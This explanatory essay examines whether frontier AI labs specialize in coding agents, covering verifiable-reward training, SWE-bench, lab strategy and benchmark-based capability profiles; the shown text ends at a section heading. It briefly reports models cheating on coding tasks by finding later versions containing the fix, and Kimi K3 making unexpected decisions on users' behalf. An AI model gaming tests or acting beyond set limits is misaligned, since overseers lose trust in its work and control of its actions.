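# Are AI labs specializing in coding agents? Uneven capabilities across frontier models and what follows from them

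## What it means for a lab to specialize in coding

Frontier AI labs are the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. The best known are Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Their main products are large language models, which take in text and produce text, including computer code. In recent years the labs have built these models into coding agents, which work on software in a loop, reading files, running commands and tests, and revising their changes until the task is done. Examples are Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex.

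Observers often say that AI labs now specialize in coding. They may mean that the companies put most of their effort there, that the models' abilities have become uneven, or that the models have lost other skills along the way. People easily confuse these claims, but evidence for one can be very poor evidence for another. Telling them apart requires some knowledge of how a lab trains a model, because the training method itself favors certain skills even before the lab chooses a strategy.

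### How labs train a frontier model

Training begins with pretraining, for which the lab gathers text and code and splits it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model predicts each token from the ones before it. After every batch of predictions, an algorithm adjusts the model's parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its output, to make the correct token slightly more probable. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), a technical report from the Chinese lab DeepSeek, describes a corpus of more than 32 trillion tokens that includes math, code, web pages and long documents. The lab doesn't grade the model on particular jobs at this stage, but it does decide how much code to include.

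Many labs then add a midtraining stage. *Priming Base Models for Agentic Post-Training* (Singhal, Jennings and colleagues, 2026) describes a recipe from the chipmaker NVIDIA that uses hundreds of billions of tokens of software repositories (a project's files), pull requests (proposed changes to those files), commit histories and build logs, plus a small share of records of agents at work. DeepSeek also added agent data in midtraining and said it did so to improve coding. A lab can therefore start specializing a model in software well before post-training, the stage that usually gets the credit.

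Post-training comes next and shapes how the model behaves and what it is good at. It usually starts with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate worked examples. Reinforcement learning follows. The model attempts a task, the attempt receives a score, and an algorithm makes the steps in high-scoring attempts more likely.

A lot depends on where the score comes from. In the older approach, reinforcement learning from human feedback, people say which answers they prefer and a second model, the reward model, learns to predict their preferences. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards drops the second model. As *Agent-RLVR* (2025) explains, the score comes instead from a grader or a set of unit tests, short programs that run a piece of software and compare its output with the expected result. In the notation of *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), with the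 sign turned around, training looks for parameters θ that maximize

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\text{verify}(y, y^*)\right] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\left(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\right)$$

Here *y* is the model's answer, *y\** is the reference the checker uses, and "verify" is typically 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail. The second term is a penalty that grows as the model in training, π<sub>θ</sub>, drifts from a reference version of itself, π<sub>ref</sub>, and β sets the size of the penalty. Developers normally compute the penalty on the training tasks, so it does not guarantee anything about behavior on other kinds of task. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy judged that this form of training had become the major new stage in the process by the end of 2025 (quoted in Willison, 2025).

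Suppose the model makes 64 attempts at fixing one bug and three of them pass. The algorithm strengthens whatever the model did in those three and weakens what it did in the rest. If all 64 fail or all 64 pass, the model learns nothing because there is no difference to learn from. Barber and Denain, writing for the research group Epoch AI, interviewed 18 people who build or use such training tasks. Several wanted at least one success in 64 or 128 attempts, and one suggested retiring a task once the model passes it about 70% of the time. A lab therefore needs a large stock of tasks at the right difficulty and has to keep replacing them. According to the interviewees, a task usually costs $200 to $2,000. Choosing which tasks to buy or build is one of the most direct ways a lab can decide what its model will be good at.

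Some labs split this stage by subject. DeepSeek trained separate specialist models for fields such as math, coding, agent work and instruction following, then combined them into one. The combined model learns by writing its own answers and matching the probabilities that the specialists assign to them. The *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes the same arrangement with twelve specialists, including a coding agent and an office-work agent.

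### From bug report to passing tests

Say a user reports that a calendar program shows the wrong weekday after February in leap years. Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* breaks this sort of job into gathering context, acting and verifying. The agent might run the project's tests, read the error messages, find and read the file that handles dates, edit the faulty lines, and run the tests again. If a test still fails, the agent starts another round from the new error message.

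In a coding agent, the model only produces text, and a surrounding program called the harness acts on it. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes OpenAI's version. The harness sends the model a prompt, and the model replies with either a closing message or a tool call, such as a request to list the files in a folder. The harness carries out the call, appends the result to the prompt and queries the model again. One user request can set off hundreds of tool calls, and the edited files they leave on the user's machine matter more than the closing message.

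A benchmark for jobs like this is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, so that people can compare models. Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023) built *SWE-bench*, the best-known benchmark for software repair. They collected about 90,000 pull requests from 12 popular Python projects on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and kept the ones that resolved a reported issue and also changed the project's tests. Then they ran those tests before and after the human programmer's fix, and kept only the cases in which at least one test went from failing to passing. That left 2,294 tasks.

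In each task, the model receives an issue report averaging 195 words and a codebase averaging 438,000 lines. It must produce a patch, a file that specifies which lines to change. The human fixes changed about 33 lines on average, so much of the difficulty lies in finding which lines to change. The scoring program applies the patch, then runs the tests that failed before the human fix to check that the bug is gone, and a median of 51 other tests to check that the patch didn't break anything else. The agent cannot see these tests (*Kozuchi Agent*, 2026). The final score is the percentage of issues resolved, and it depends on both the model and its harness.

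*Knowledge-Centric Automated Issue Resolution* (2026) surveys the benchmarks that researchers have since built on this pattern. SWE-bench Verified is a subset of 500 tasks that people checked by hand, SWE-bench Pro has longer and harder tasks, and other versions cover languages besides Python.

### Why software suits reinforcement learning

A lab can train a model with much the same setup that scores one on SWE-bench. It needs different tasks and a way to update the model's parameters based on the results. *RL Environments and RL for Science* (Kourabi and Patel, 2026) describes an automated pipeline that produced 21,336 usable tasks from 450,000 GitHub pull requests, with a language model writing the installation instructions for each project. Other pipelines plant bugs in working code and keep the ones that make a test fail. DeepSeek used 24,667 coding tasks from GitHub to train an earlier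 model, V3.2. Programmers had written the tests over many years for their own purposes, which gave labs a larger supply of machine-graded exercises than probably any other profession has produced.

In *Verifiability*, Karpathy says a model can practice a task if the task can be reset, the model can attempt it many times, and an automatic process can reward each attempt. The calendar bug meets all three conditions. Software restores the project to its broken state in moments, the tests usually finish quickly, and copies can run side by side. Kourabi and Patel report that the infrastructure behind the Chinese model Kimi supports more than 10,000 environments at once.

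An essay is harder to check than code. Two good readers may disagree about it, and Jason Wei points out in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* that checking every statement in an essay can take longer than writing it. Wei's other example is a new diet, which anyone can propose in a sentence but which would take years to test. A choice of research direction is even harder to judge. The results come months later and also depend on luck and the skill of the people who did the work, and nobody can rerun the year with the other choice.

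Wei turns this into a "verifier's law": how easily one can train AI to do a task is proportional to how verifiable the task is. As evidence, Wei notes that AI has solved most of the benchmarks people have proposed. But Wei also notes that benchmarks without quick, objective checks struggle to become popular, so this evidence comes mostly from tasks that are easy to verify. The law is a plausible rule of thumb, but the record of solved benchmarks can't establish it.

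The contrast between code and essays is also a matter of degree. For tasks without a clean check, DeepSeek writes rubrics and has the model judge the attempts against them, so essays can be used in reinforcement learning too, though with a less dependable score. Tests also check only some of what a good engineer cares about. One researcher told Barber and Denain that many solutions may pass the tests while some have better design trade-offs. Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) similarly object in *Beyond Binary Verifiable Rewards* that a pass/fail reward treats a careful debugging session and a sloppy one alike if both end in a pass. Models can also cheat, for example by looking up later versions of the project that already contain the fix. Training against tests therefore directly makes models better at passing tests, and how much it improves their software engineering more broadly depends on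 how good the tests are.

### Focus, neglect and interference

A model's capability profile is the pattern of its strengths and weaknesses across kinds of task. *Using profiles of cognitive capability to assess AI suitability for workplace tasks* (2026), for instance, estimates each AI system's ability on eight dimensions, from language to action planning, and treats the pattern of those estimates separately from their overall level. A single-number scale such as the Epoch Capabilities Index, which Epoch AI fits to scores on many benchmarks, summarizes the overall level. A lab specializes when it deliberately steers a model's profile toward one kind of task.

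In a hypothetical case, a lab's new model scores 70 on a coding test, up from 40 for last year's model, and 55 on a legal drafting test, up from 50.

Specializing in coding can mean that the company focused on it. The evidence for this is in the lab's budgets, hiring, purchases of training tasks, mix of training data and products. Coding scores are weak evidence, since coding might have improved more than other skills with the same amount of training.

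Saying that a lab neglected legal drafting means that the skill improved more slowly than it could have because the lab put its effort elsewhere. The score of 55 can't show this without the score the model would have reached if the lab had spread its work more evenly, which was perhaps 62. The best substitute for that missing score is a comparison of two training runs of equal size with different mixtures of tasks, but outsiders almost never see such a pair for a frontier model. They can compare labs with different priorities, or one lab's rate of progress before and after it changed priorities, but labs differ in many ways at once, and progress on any test slows as scores near the maximum.

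Interference is the stronger claim that training on code made legal drafting worse. In the invented case the drafting score rose, so there is no sign of interference, though other training could have more than made up for a loss. A fall from 50 to 45 between two released models would suggest interference but not prove it, because labs change a great deal between releases. Testing the same model before and after a stretch of training on code alone would settle the question. Developers do worry about interference. According to *K2-Horizon* (2026), a report on a family of open models, the team trained its experts separately partly because uneven learning signals can speed up some domains at the expense of others. If one expert gets worse at drafting contracts but the finished model learns drafting from a different expert, the loss does no harm, so a loss measured partway through training may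 not appear in the finished model.

Training on one skill can also improve another, which is transfer. Shu and Wei (2026), in *Artificial Jagged Intelligence as Uneven Optimization Energy Allocation*, put all of this into one formal picture (this is Peng Wei, not the Wei of the verifier's law). They write *C<sub>i</sub>* for a model's performance on skill *i*, as a function of its parameters, and define the coupling between two skills as

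$$\kappa_{ij} = \frac{\langle \nabla C_i, \nabla C_j \rangle}{\lVert \nabla C_i \rVert \, \lVert \nabla C_j \rVert}$$

The gradient ∇*C<sub>i</sub>* is the direction of parameter change that improves skill *i* fastest, so κ is the cosine of the angle between two such directions. If κ is positive for coding and drafting, a step that improves coding also improves drafting. If κ is negative, the same step makes drafting worse, which is interference. If κ is zero, coding practice affects drafting only by using up training budget, which is pure neglect. Shu and Wei also prove a trade-off theorem for a fixed budget, but it assumes that no skill under study gets worse during training, so it covers neglect, while the coupling term covers interference.

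No measurements support these definitions. Under them, coupling depends on the model's current parameters, so results from a small model, or from early in training, may not apply to a large model or to later training. The theorem also assumes a fixed budget, but a real lab's budget can grow. A company that earns enough from coding agents to buy more computing power could focus on coding and still improve its models' other skills faster than it otherwise would have.

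### Chosen and inherent unevenness

Researchers often call the capabilities of current models "jagged". *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) describes high competence in some areas and high error in others, and a good average can hide the weak areas. Jaggedness does not by itself show that anyone intended it.

Some of this unevenness may be inherent, because certain tasks are harder for this kind of system whatever its maker intends. *Cognitive Dark Matter* (2026) attributes jaggedness to missing abilities such as metacognition (monitoring one's own thinking) and cognitive flexibility. Karpathy attributes it to the training method, which improves skills faster when they can be checked automatically. On either account, a lab with no particular interest in software could still produce a model that is unusually good at coding.

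Labs also choose some of the unevenness. *Coding as the epicenter of AI progress*, published in the newsletter Interconnects in September 2025, argued for focusing on code because chat had leveled off, few people gain directly from better theoretical mathematics, and coding was useful to many people and still visibly improving. OpenAI had just released GPT-5-Codex, a version of its general model GPT-5 tuned further for coding. When two models from the same lab and generation differ in this way, the difference reflects a decision by the lab.

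In principle, comparing labs can distinguish inherent unevenness from chosen unevenness. Inherent unevenness should be similar across labs and persist when a lab shifts its spending, while chosen unevenness should vary with each lab's priorities. But labs may all make the same choice for the same reasons. One founder told Barber and Denain that labs weigh heavily "what's valuable and what is quantifiable", and code is both. If every lab favors code, the similarity between labs can't show whether the unevenness is inherent or chosen. Labs can also make work easier to check by paying experts to write test cases or rubrics for it, so some unevenness that looks inherent today may exist only because no one has paid for that yet.

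If labs are specializing in coding, three consequences could follow. AI research consists largely of writing and running software, so good coding agents could speed up AI research and help build their own successors. Evaluations could stop measuring general ability if they rely on the same checkable tasks that labs train on, and this includes time horizons, which measure ability by the length of task a model can complete. Finally, a shared focus on coding could change how labs compete, because they would be selling similar products to the same customers, and it could affect how easily a lab that falls behind can catch up.

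## What the labs say and where they put their resources

Labs rarely publish how they divide computing power and staff time between software and everything else, so outsiders infer it from executives' remarks, leaked speeches to staff, product launches and closures, and the posts that accompany new models.

These records can show what a lab intended, but not how its choices affected a model's skills. A lab could spend heavily on coding and get little for it. Better pretraining could also improve its models' legal skills in a year when nobody there worked on law. Some records are also more trustworthy than others. An executive's admission that a new model writes badly is more credible than praise for its coding, because the praise helps sell the model.

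### OpenAI drops its "side quests"

Users had complained that GPT-5.2's prose was unwieldy and harder to read than that of the older GPT-4.5. "I think we just screwed that up," OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, replied at a town hall for developers in January 2026, as quoted in Search Engine Journal's *Sam Altman Says OpenAI “Screwed Up” GPT-5.2 Writing Quality*. He explained that OpenAI had decided to put most of its effort on GPT-5.2 into intelligence, reasoning, coding and engineering. The company had limited capacity, he said, and "sometimes we focus on one thing and neglect another."

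OpenAI's product announcements fit this account. When it introduced GPT-4.5 in February 2025, it emphasized natural conversation and help with writing. Its post on GPT-5.2 focused on spreadsheets, presentations, tool use and code, and mentioned writing only briefly.

Altman's remark is good evidence that OpenAI made a choice, but it doesn't separate coding from reasoning, which helps with almost any task. He gave no figures, so the share that went to coding alone could have been large or modest. His explanation also suggests that OpenAI neglected the model's prose, since he blamed limited capacity and didn't suggest that training on code had damaged it.

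Altman told the developers that he expected "very good general purpose models" to matter most in the future, and that even a model built for coding should write well. He hoped that later versions of GPT-5 would write much better than GPT-4.5, but gave no date.

Two months later, OpenAI began to narrow its range of products. Fidji Simo, who ran its applications business, told a company-wide meeting in March 2026 that "we cannot miss this moment because we are distracted by side quests." The Wall Street Journal obtained the remarks, and Quartz summarized the Journal's report. Simo called Anthropic's gains a "wake-up call" and said OpenAI had to "nail productivity," particularly for business customers. Altman and the chief research officer, Mark Chen, were deciding which projects to cut back. Former employees described an earlier period of confusion, when computing power shifted unpredictably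 between teams.

Simo's remarks come to us through press reports, but a second outlet, CNBC, gave a similar account. According to Axios' *OpenAI pivots from consumer hype to business reality*, CNBC reported that Simo told staff the company was "orienting aggressively" toward productive uses and pausing side quests to focus on coding and business users. A speech to employees is also better evidence of intent than a press release, because the staff would have to act on it.

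It is less clear what counted as a side quest. Tech Brew's *OpenAI’s new main quest is an old one* gave its own list, which included the Sora video app, the Atlas web browser, shopping tools, consumer devices and ChatGPT Health. At least two of these projects continued after the speech. Altman indicated that the hardware work would go on, and OpenAI soon included Atlas in its plans for a combined desktop app. The company had also announced a change of priorities before without entirely following through. In December 2025, after Google's latest Gemini model topped the leaderboards, Altman reportedly declared a "code red" and put other projects aside to improve ChatGPT, but new launches continued.

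On March 24, 2026, OpenAI announced that it would discontinue Sora, its video app, which had reached the top of Apple's App Store after its launch in September 2025. Axios' *OpenAI to discontinue Sora video app* reported that Sora had been using a lot of computing power, and that the company wanted to narrow its focus and free up people and computing resources. OpenAI also gave up a deal under which Disney would have licensed more than 200 characters to Sora and invested $1 billion. It ruled out moving video generation into ChatGPT, a plan Quartz had reported earlier.

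OpenAI gave something up by closing Sora, so the closure is stronger evidence of its priorities than a speech. But the company had plenty of reasons to close Sora that had nothing to do with coding. Downloads had fallen 45% by January. The app lost money and had drawn complaints about deepfakes and unauthorized videos of public figures, a liability for a company that might soon go public. OpenAI also said that Sora's researchers would work on simulating the physical world for robotics, so at least some of the people it freed up did not move to coding.

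In interviews for *Inside OpenAI's super app plan* (Heath, 2026), the leaders of Codex describe a plan that extends well beyond programmers. Thibault Sottiaux, the head of Codex, expected that within six months AI would change the rest of knowledge work as it had changed engineering. Alexander Embiricos, the product lead, wanted to put the Codex agent in front of ChatGPT's 900 million users without making them learn anything new. A company with this plan would invest in coding agents partly for what they can do outside software, so its spending on Codex would overstate its interest in coding itself.

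### Anthropic's early work on code

Anthropic's interest in code goes back further. On July 7, 2026, the company published *The Making of Claude Code*, an oral history told by its employees. The Chinese outlet Zimubang (字母榜) retold it at length in *亲历者讲述：Claude Code是怎样炼成的？* (2026). Dawn Drain, who joined in 2021, recalled spending most of the first three years trying to build a model that could program at least as well as Drain. The researchers began by asking a model to write one small function and then test it, and the functions were often terrible.

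Drain and colleagues in reinforcement learning then connected the model to a command line that stayed open between steps, so that it could run its code and see the output. In 2023 another team added tools for searching files. Drain spent what she called an embarrassingly long time teaching the model to write a diff, the list of deleted and added lines that programmers use to record a change. The result was an internal tool named clide, which was slow and awkward but could run a hundred copies of a small Claude model in parallel to read a folder.

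The same oral history also gives a strategic reason for the work. *腾讯、阿里、字节的两场仗* (Zhao Yanqiu 赵艳秋, 2026), an article on Chinese companies' late start in coding, reports that Anthropic's reinforcement learning team built a platform in early 2022 to train models to complete software tasks on their own. The team believed that the path to artificial general intelligence, AI with the full range of human abilities, very likely ran through automating software engineering on a large scale. Anthropic's first product was a coding assistant inside VS Code, a popular code editor. Zhao dates it to 2021, while Zimubang places it around 2022.

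Anthropic published these recollections of its own foresight after its work on coding had succeeded, and companies don't usually publish oral histories of projects that failed. The details about diffs and failed functions are specific enough to make the early research credible, but they don't show how much of Anthropic's total effort went into it. Zhao quotes Huang Tiejun, who chairs the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, as saying that Anthropic trained on 4.2 trillion tokens of code, over a third of the total. That figure would help, but Huang doesn't work at Anthropic and Zhao gives no source for it.

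Claude Code owed a good deal to luck. Ben Mann, an Anthropic co-founder, began setting up an experimental division called Labs in January 2024, after noticing that nobody yet sold a coding agent that could really do the work. Boris Cherny joined Labs that September and planned to make a small code-checking tool, but Mann told him to aim higher. Cherny's first demonstration took about two days to build and got two or three likes on the company's internal chat. The next day, he found a colleague using it to write code. The head of engineering at Labs recalled that by the end of the year, the project had taken up almost all of the division's resources.

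Bloomberg's *The Surprise Hit That Made Anthropic Into an AI Juggernaut* (2026) likewise describes Claude Code as a side project. Its popularity inside the company surprised the chief executive, Dario Amodei, who asked whether Cherny was forcing engineers to use it. The two stories are compatible if Anthropic bet early on coding and found the product later. Anthropic began training models for code years before Claude Code had customers, so the product's success can't explain why the company started, though it may well explain why it continued.

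### The companies that started later

China's large technology companies had the same opportunity but mostly didn't take it at first. According to Zhao, until mid-2025 they measured themselves against OpenAI and copied its range of products. An employee of the Chinese lab Zhipu recalled that programming looked like a small niche by comparison. A developer at one large company remembered a coding team of a few dozen people who didn't have much to do.

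Judging by their marketing budgets for the 2026 Lunar New Year, they wanted chatbot users instead. Tencent set aside 1 billion yuan for cash gifts through its assistant, and Alibaba spent 3 billion yuan on free milk tea through the Qwen app. By then they were also building coding products. Alibaba had drawn people from several teams into months of closed development and launched a coding tool, Qoder, in August 2025. Tencent launched CodeBuddy in September, and ByteDance, which owns TikTok, released a business version of its tool Trae at the end of the year. Zhao reports that management paid more attention once foreign coding products were clearly selling well.

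These companies could train on code, and some already sold coding tools, but they gave other products priority until they saw a market. This suggests that not every lab with a large language model moves into coding automatically. But their lag was only partly a choice. One senior employee blamed a shortage of computing power, and others told Zhao about internal competition for resources and time spent on custom projects for clients.

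Smaller Chinese labs committed sooner. Zhipu's staff argued for many nights after DeepSeek released its R1 model in early 2025, then decided to bet on coding and agents. In March 2026 its chief executive named Anthropic as the company to match. Moonshot, which makes the Kimi models, stopped large-scale advertising of its chatbot and put the money back into models.

Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July 2026 as a model for long coding jobs, knowledge work and reasoning, and its launch post lists coding first among the model's uses (Kimi, 2026). In a list of known limitations, Moonshot acknowledged a drawback of its training choices, as Altman did in his comment on writing. It warned that K3 may make unexpected decisions on the user's behalf when it meets a small problem or an ambiguous request, because its training emphasized long and difficult tasks. Users who want an agent to stay within set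 limits have to write those limits into its instructions.

Outside accounts of K3's priorities differ. The research firm SemiAnalysis calls the model's positioning "explicitly agentic and coding-first." *Kimi K3*, a newsletter summary by arxiviq, describes reinforcement learning across general, agentic and coding domains. *From BERT to Frontier Agents* (Kaliaperumal, 2026) makes the strongest claim, that "specialization is manufactured, not accidental," and cites K3's training and a 2.5-fold gain in efficiency from its new architecture. But Moonshot describes that gain as a general improvement in how well the model turns computing power into ability, so it isn't evidence of specialization. The stated emphasis on long, hard tasks is better evidence, although such tasks need not involve code.

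*Meta turns its engineers into trainers in coding race* (Li, August 2026) reported that Meta was trying to catch up with Anthropic and OpenAI through a public product launch and an "unusually aggressive internal training campaign." The report comes from DigiTimes, a Taiwanese trade publication, and isn't a statement by Meta. If it is right, Meta has assigned some of its most expensive staff to improving a model's coding, which is stronger evidence that coding is a priority than a public statement would be.

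Comments from Chinese developers suggest why a lab would want its engineers to do this. A member of Huawei Cloud's coding team told Zhao that the most valuable data now concerns how to use tools and understand a project's structure, and that GitHub doesn't contain it. A company's own code may not be a good substitute. An employee of one large Chinese firm described much of its code as an accumulated mess. Tencent is trying to get more useful training data from its everyday business, a plan that the researcher Yao Shunyu proposed after joining in late 2025.

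Google's intentions are harder to document. An unnamed AI specialist told Zhao in August 2026 that Google had the models, computing power, people and code it needed, yet its coding product was still not strong. The specialist said that a large company's main model has to serve chat, search, images and many industries, so programming gets only part of the company's attention. This is one person's opinion, but it fits the events of December 2025, when Gemini's general performance was strong enough to alarm OpenAI.

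### Why coding

Labs and commentators offer three reasons for concentrating on code. Coding agents earn money, are easier to train because their work can be checked automatically, and may help build better AI.

The commercial reason is the easiest to document. Simo gave a version of it when she asked OpenAI's staff to concentrate on productivity for businesses. Arun Chandrasekaran of the research firm Gartner told Tech Brew that business customers bring larger and more predictable revenue, and that the return on money spent on coding is clearer. Yang Zhilin, Moonshot's founder, estimated in June 2026 that programming accounted for more than 90% of the tokens that models process, but he pointed out that the world has no more than 30 million programmers and over a billion knowledge workers. If revenue is the motive, one would expect labs to expand from coding into office work, and they have.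 Anthropic launched Cowork for people who don't program, OpenAI is extending Codex to ChatGPT's users, and Tencent built its office agent, WorkBuddy, on top of CodeBuddy.

Researchers such as Karpathy and Wei have made the argument about automatic checks, and Fast Company's *Why AI labs are betting big on AI coding* repeated it for a general audience in June 2026. Altman and Simo didn't mention it in the remarks above. The argument explains why effort spent on coding gets results, but a company would still need a reason to want those results. Many mathematics problems also have answers that a program can check, so if this were the only reason, labs would favor mathematics about as much as software.

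Anthropic's reinforcement learning team gave the third reason in 2022, if the oral history is accurate. The company has since written about it at length in *When AI builds itself* (June 2026), which says that Anthropic is delegating a growing share of AI development to its own models and that this speeds up its work. Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, told Axios that the company saw signs that AI progress would accelerate (*Anthropic warns AI could soon help build its own successors*, 2026). On a smaller scale, Moonshot has reported that late in K3's development, an early version of the model did most of the team's work on kernels, the small programs that carry out a model's calculations on a chip.

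Fast Company suggests that this may be the main motive at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, ahead of revenue, but it quotes nobody from those companies in support. *When AI builds itself* describes the effects of coding agents on Anthropic's work and warns that fully automated AI development could make it harder for people to keep control, but it doesn't give this as Anthropic's motive. Skeptics doubt these claims. Mark Riedl, a computer scientist at Georgia Tech, accused the big AI companies of joining a "hype train" over self-improvement, and Scientific American notes that such statements can look like business strategy. A company that hopes to raise money has an obvious interest in being seen as close to a breakthrough.

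Documents like these may not reveal whether the commercial or the research motive is stronger, because the same work serves both. When Anthropic improves Claude Code, it has a better product to sell and its engineers have a better tool. The two motives would conflict only if a lab had to choose between them, for instance if it had to decide whether to use its chips to serve paying customers or to run more agents on its own research.

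### Investment outside software

The same labs also invest in fields that have little to do with selling coding agents. Clark singled out science and medicine as areas where faster AI progress looked especially promising. Anthropic's website lists a version of Claude for science and services for healthcare and the life sciences. OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, and it published results for the GPT-5.6 models on a professional health benchmark and advanced mathematics as well as programming.

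A lab can sell a product to hospitals without having trained its model for medicine. It may have taken its general model and added connections to medical databases, a privacy agreement and a sales team. Anthropic's website menu is consistent with either possibility. It lists eight industries, from government to nonprofits, but only two "use cases", AI agents and coding.

Scientific results are better evidence of ability, but some of them depend on coding skill. In one of Moonshot's demonstrations, K3 reproduced known relations between the properties of neutron stars. It cross-checked more than 20 papers, found inconsistencies in published formulas, and tested over 300 mathematical descriptions of the stars' matter. Moonshot estimated that an experienced researcher would need one or two weeks for work that took K3 about two hours. K3 did much of the work by writing more than 3,000 lines of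 Python, so a lab that cared only about coding agents could have produced this result with little effort aimed at astrophysics.

That explanation doesn't work as well for mathematics. In July 2026, Claude Opus 5 scored 42 out of 42 on that year's International Mathematical Olympiad problems, as Kaliaperumal notes. The Olympiad is a contest for the world's best high school students. The model had no tools, so it had to write out the proofs without running programs to find or check answers. Anthropic has prioritized code for longer than any other lab, yet it also built a model that could write these proofs.

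## What benchmark scores show about the shape of each lab's models

Claude Opus 5's full marks on the Olympiad don't show whether the model is better at mathematics or at software. Kaliaperumal reports that it also resolved 97% of the issues in SWE-bench Verified in independent testing. Comparing the two results is of little use without knowing which test is harder, and the usual way to find out is to compare other models' scores on both.

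### How Epoch's index turns scores into a profile

The Epoch Capabilities Index, or ECI, gives every model *m* one number for its capability, *C<sub>m</sub>*. It gives every benchmark *b* two numbers, a difficulty *D<sub>b</sub>* and a slope *a<sub>b</sub>*. The model's predicted score on the benchmark is then

$$\text{predicted score} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-a_b (C_m - D_b)}}$$

If the model's capability equals the benchmark's difficulty, the predicted score is 50%. The slope sets how quickly scores rise as capability increases. On a hypothetical benchmark with a difficulty of 145 and a slope of 0.1, a model with a capability of 150 should score 62%, and one with a capability of 160 should score 82%. Another ten points of capability would raise the score only to 92%, because the curve flattens near the top.

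At the start, nobody knows any of these numbers except the scores. A computer searches for the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that bring the predicted scores as close as possible to the real ones, for all models and benchmarks together. This works even if most models have taken only some of the tests, provided the tests overlap enough. Epoch AI requires at least four benchmark scores per model, and fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. When the index launched, a gain of five points went with roughly a doubling of a model's time horizon. (Anthropic has an internal version with about 300 models, according to the explainer *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*.)

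A single score can't show how a model's capability varies across fields, so Epoch AI also computes scores for particular fields, using a method explained in *Domain-specific ECI*. Epoch keeps the benchmark difficulties and slopes from the general fit, excludes scores from outside the field, and refits the model's capability to the remaining scores.

Suppose a model scores 82% on the invented benchmark above, which tests software, and 50% on a mathematics benchmark with the same slope and a difficulty of 150. The software score alone implies a capability of 160, and the mathematics score 150. The single capability that fits both scores with the smallest squared errors is about 154, which predicts 71% on software and 60% on mathematics. Measured in capability points, the model therefore overperforms on software by about six and underperforms on mathematics by about four.

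Real field scores require at least two benchmarks on which the model scored between 5% and 95%. Outside that range, tiny differences in score imply large differences in capability. With a slope of 0.1, going from 96% to 98% would raise the implied capability by seven points, even though the gain might come from a few lucky answers. Opus 5's 97% on SWE-bench Verified is therefore a poor measure of its software ability.

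Even general scores are fairly uncertain. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* lists Google's Gemini 3 Pro at 154.0, with a confidence interval from 151.5 to 158.4. Scores for a single field are based on fewer benchmarks, so they will usually be even less certain.

### The general factor and "Claudiness"

The ranking of labs' models on coding tests is a fairly good guide to their ranking in mathematics, which it would not be if the models had very different strengths. Epoch AI calculated rank correlations between benchmarks, using a set in which every pair had at least five models in common. A rank correlation is 1 if two benchmarks put the models in the same order and 0 if the two orders are unrelated. The median was 0.79 for pairs from the same field and 0.68 for pairs from different fields.

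The wide range of model release dates inflates both figures. Some benchmarks cover models from GPT-2 XL, released in 2019, to Claude Opus 4.5, released in 2025, and almost any test would rank the newer model higher. The correlations would probably be lower among models released within the same few months, which is the comparison that matters for judging labs' priorities.

Principal component analysis is a way to look for structure behind such correlations. Given a table of scores with a row for each model and a column for each benchmark, it finds the weighted sum of the columns that accounts for as much of the variation between models as possible. This is the first component. The second is the weighted sum that accounts for most of what remains, and so on. In Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, an analysis from late 2025, the first component accounted for about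 half of the variance. Its weights were all positive and fairly similar, such as 0.30 for GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science, and 0.23 for SWE-bench Verified, so a model with a high value on this component is good at most of what the benchmarks test.

The second component was only borderline significant, since random tables of the same shape produce components nearly as large. It gave high positive weights to four tests of agents: working in a simulated company (The Agent Company), operating a desktop computer (OSUniverse and OSWorld) and playing the factory-building game Factorio. It gave negative weights to two vision tests and to the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of very difficult math problems. Epoch's analyst showed this list to a colleague, who said "it's Claude." The five models with the highest values were all from Anthropic. The five with the lowest were all from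 OpenAI and ranged from GPT-4o-mini to the far more capable GPT-5. One would expect such a range if the component captures the shape of a model's abilities and not their level.

Epoch's analyst took this as a sign that Anthropic was deliberately making Claude this way. But the component reflects performance on agent tasks more than on coding. SWE-bench Verified isn't among its most heavily weighted benchmarks, and a lab could do well on the desktop tests without being unusually good at fixing software.

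The data also had many gaps. A model needed only eight benchmark scores to be included, and Epoch estimated the missing ones from the five most similar models, giving closer matches more weight. If a Claude model's closest matches are other Claude models, this makes Claude models look more alike than their test results do. Since the extremes all come from Anthropic and OpenAI, the component may mainly describe the difference between those two labs. A peculiarity of a lab with only a few models in the table, such as DeepSeek, could easily go unnoticed.

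In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, Krakauer (2026) asked whether the general factor has weakened as labs' models have diverged. The study collected scores for 39 models on 14 benchmarks. Only 19 of the models had scores on all five core tests, which cover general knowledge, school arithmetic, contest mathematics, short programs and graduate-level science. The first component explained 92% of the variance on these tests for models from March 2023 to March 2024, and 77% for models from April to September 2024. Krakauer attributes the fall to specialization, including fine-tuning for code.

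I would expect some of that fall without any specialization.

The first period lasted 13 months and the second only six, so the first includes more of the improvement over time that raises all scores together. When Krakauer removed the time trend from all 19 models, the general factor's share fell from 90% to the same 77%. Each period also contains only seven models, and Krakauer describes most of the results as provisional.

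Krakauer also removed the general factor and compared what was left of each score. The leftovers for short programs and graduate science had a correlation of −0.68, and Krakauer concludes that improving one ability weakens another. But arithmetic alone produces much of this pattern. If five tests count about equally toward the general factor, a model's five leftovers must add up to roughly zero, so a model that does better than expected on some tests must do worse than expected on others. If the leftovers are also similar in size, their average correlation will be near −0.25 whatever the data, and Krakauer found −0.24. Which tests group together may still be informative, but comparisons with randomly shuffled scores did not confirm a second factor in any of the study's analyses.

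A more flexible index could replace the single capability in Epoch's formula with several and weight them differently for each benchmark. The gaps in the table are again a problem, because when most scores are missing, very different sets of abilities can fit the known scores equally well. The analyst then has to add assumptions to choose between them.

### Claude in software and mathematics

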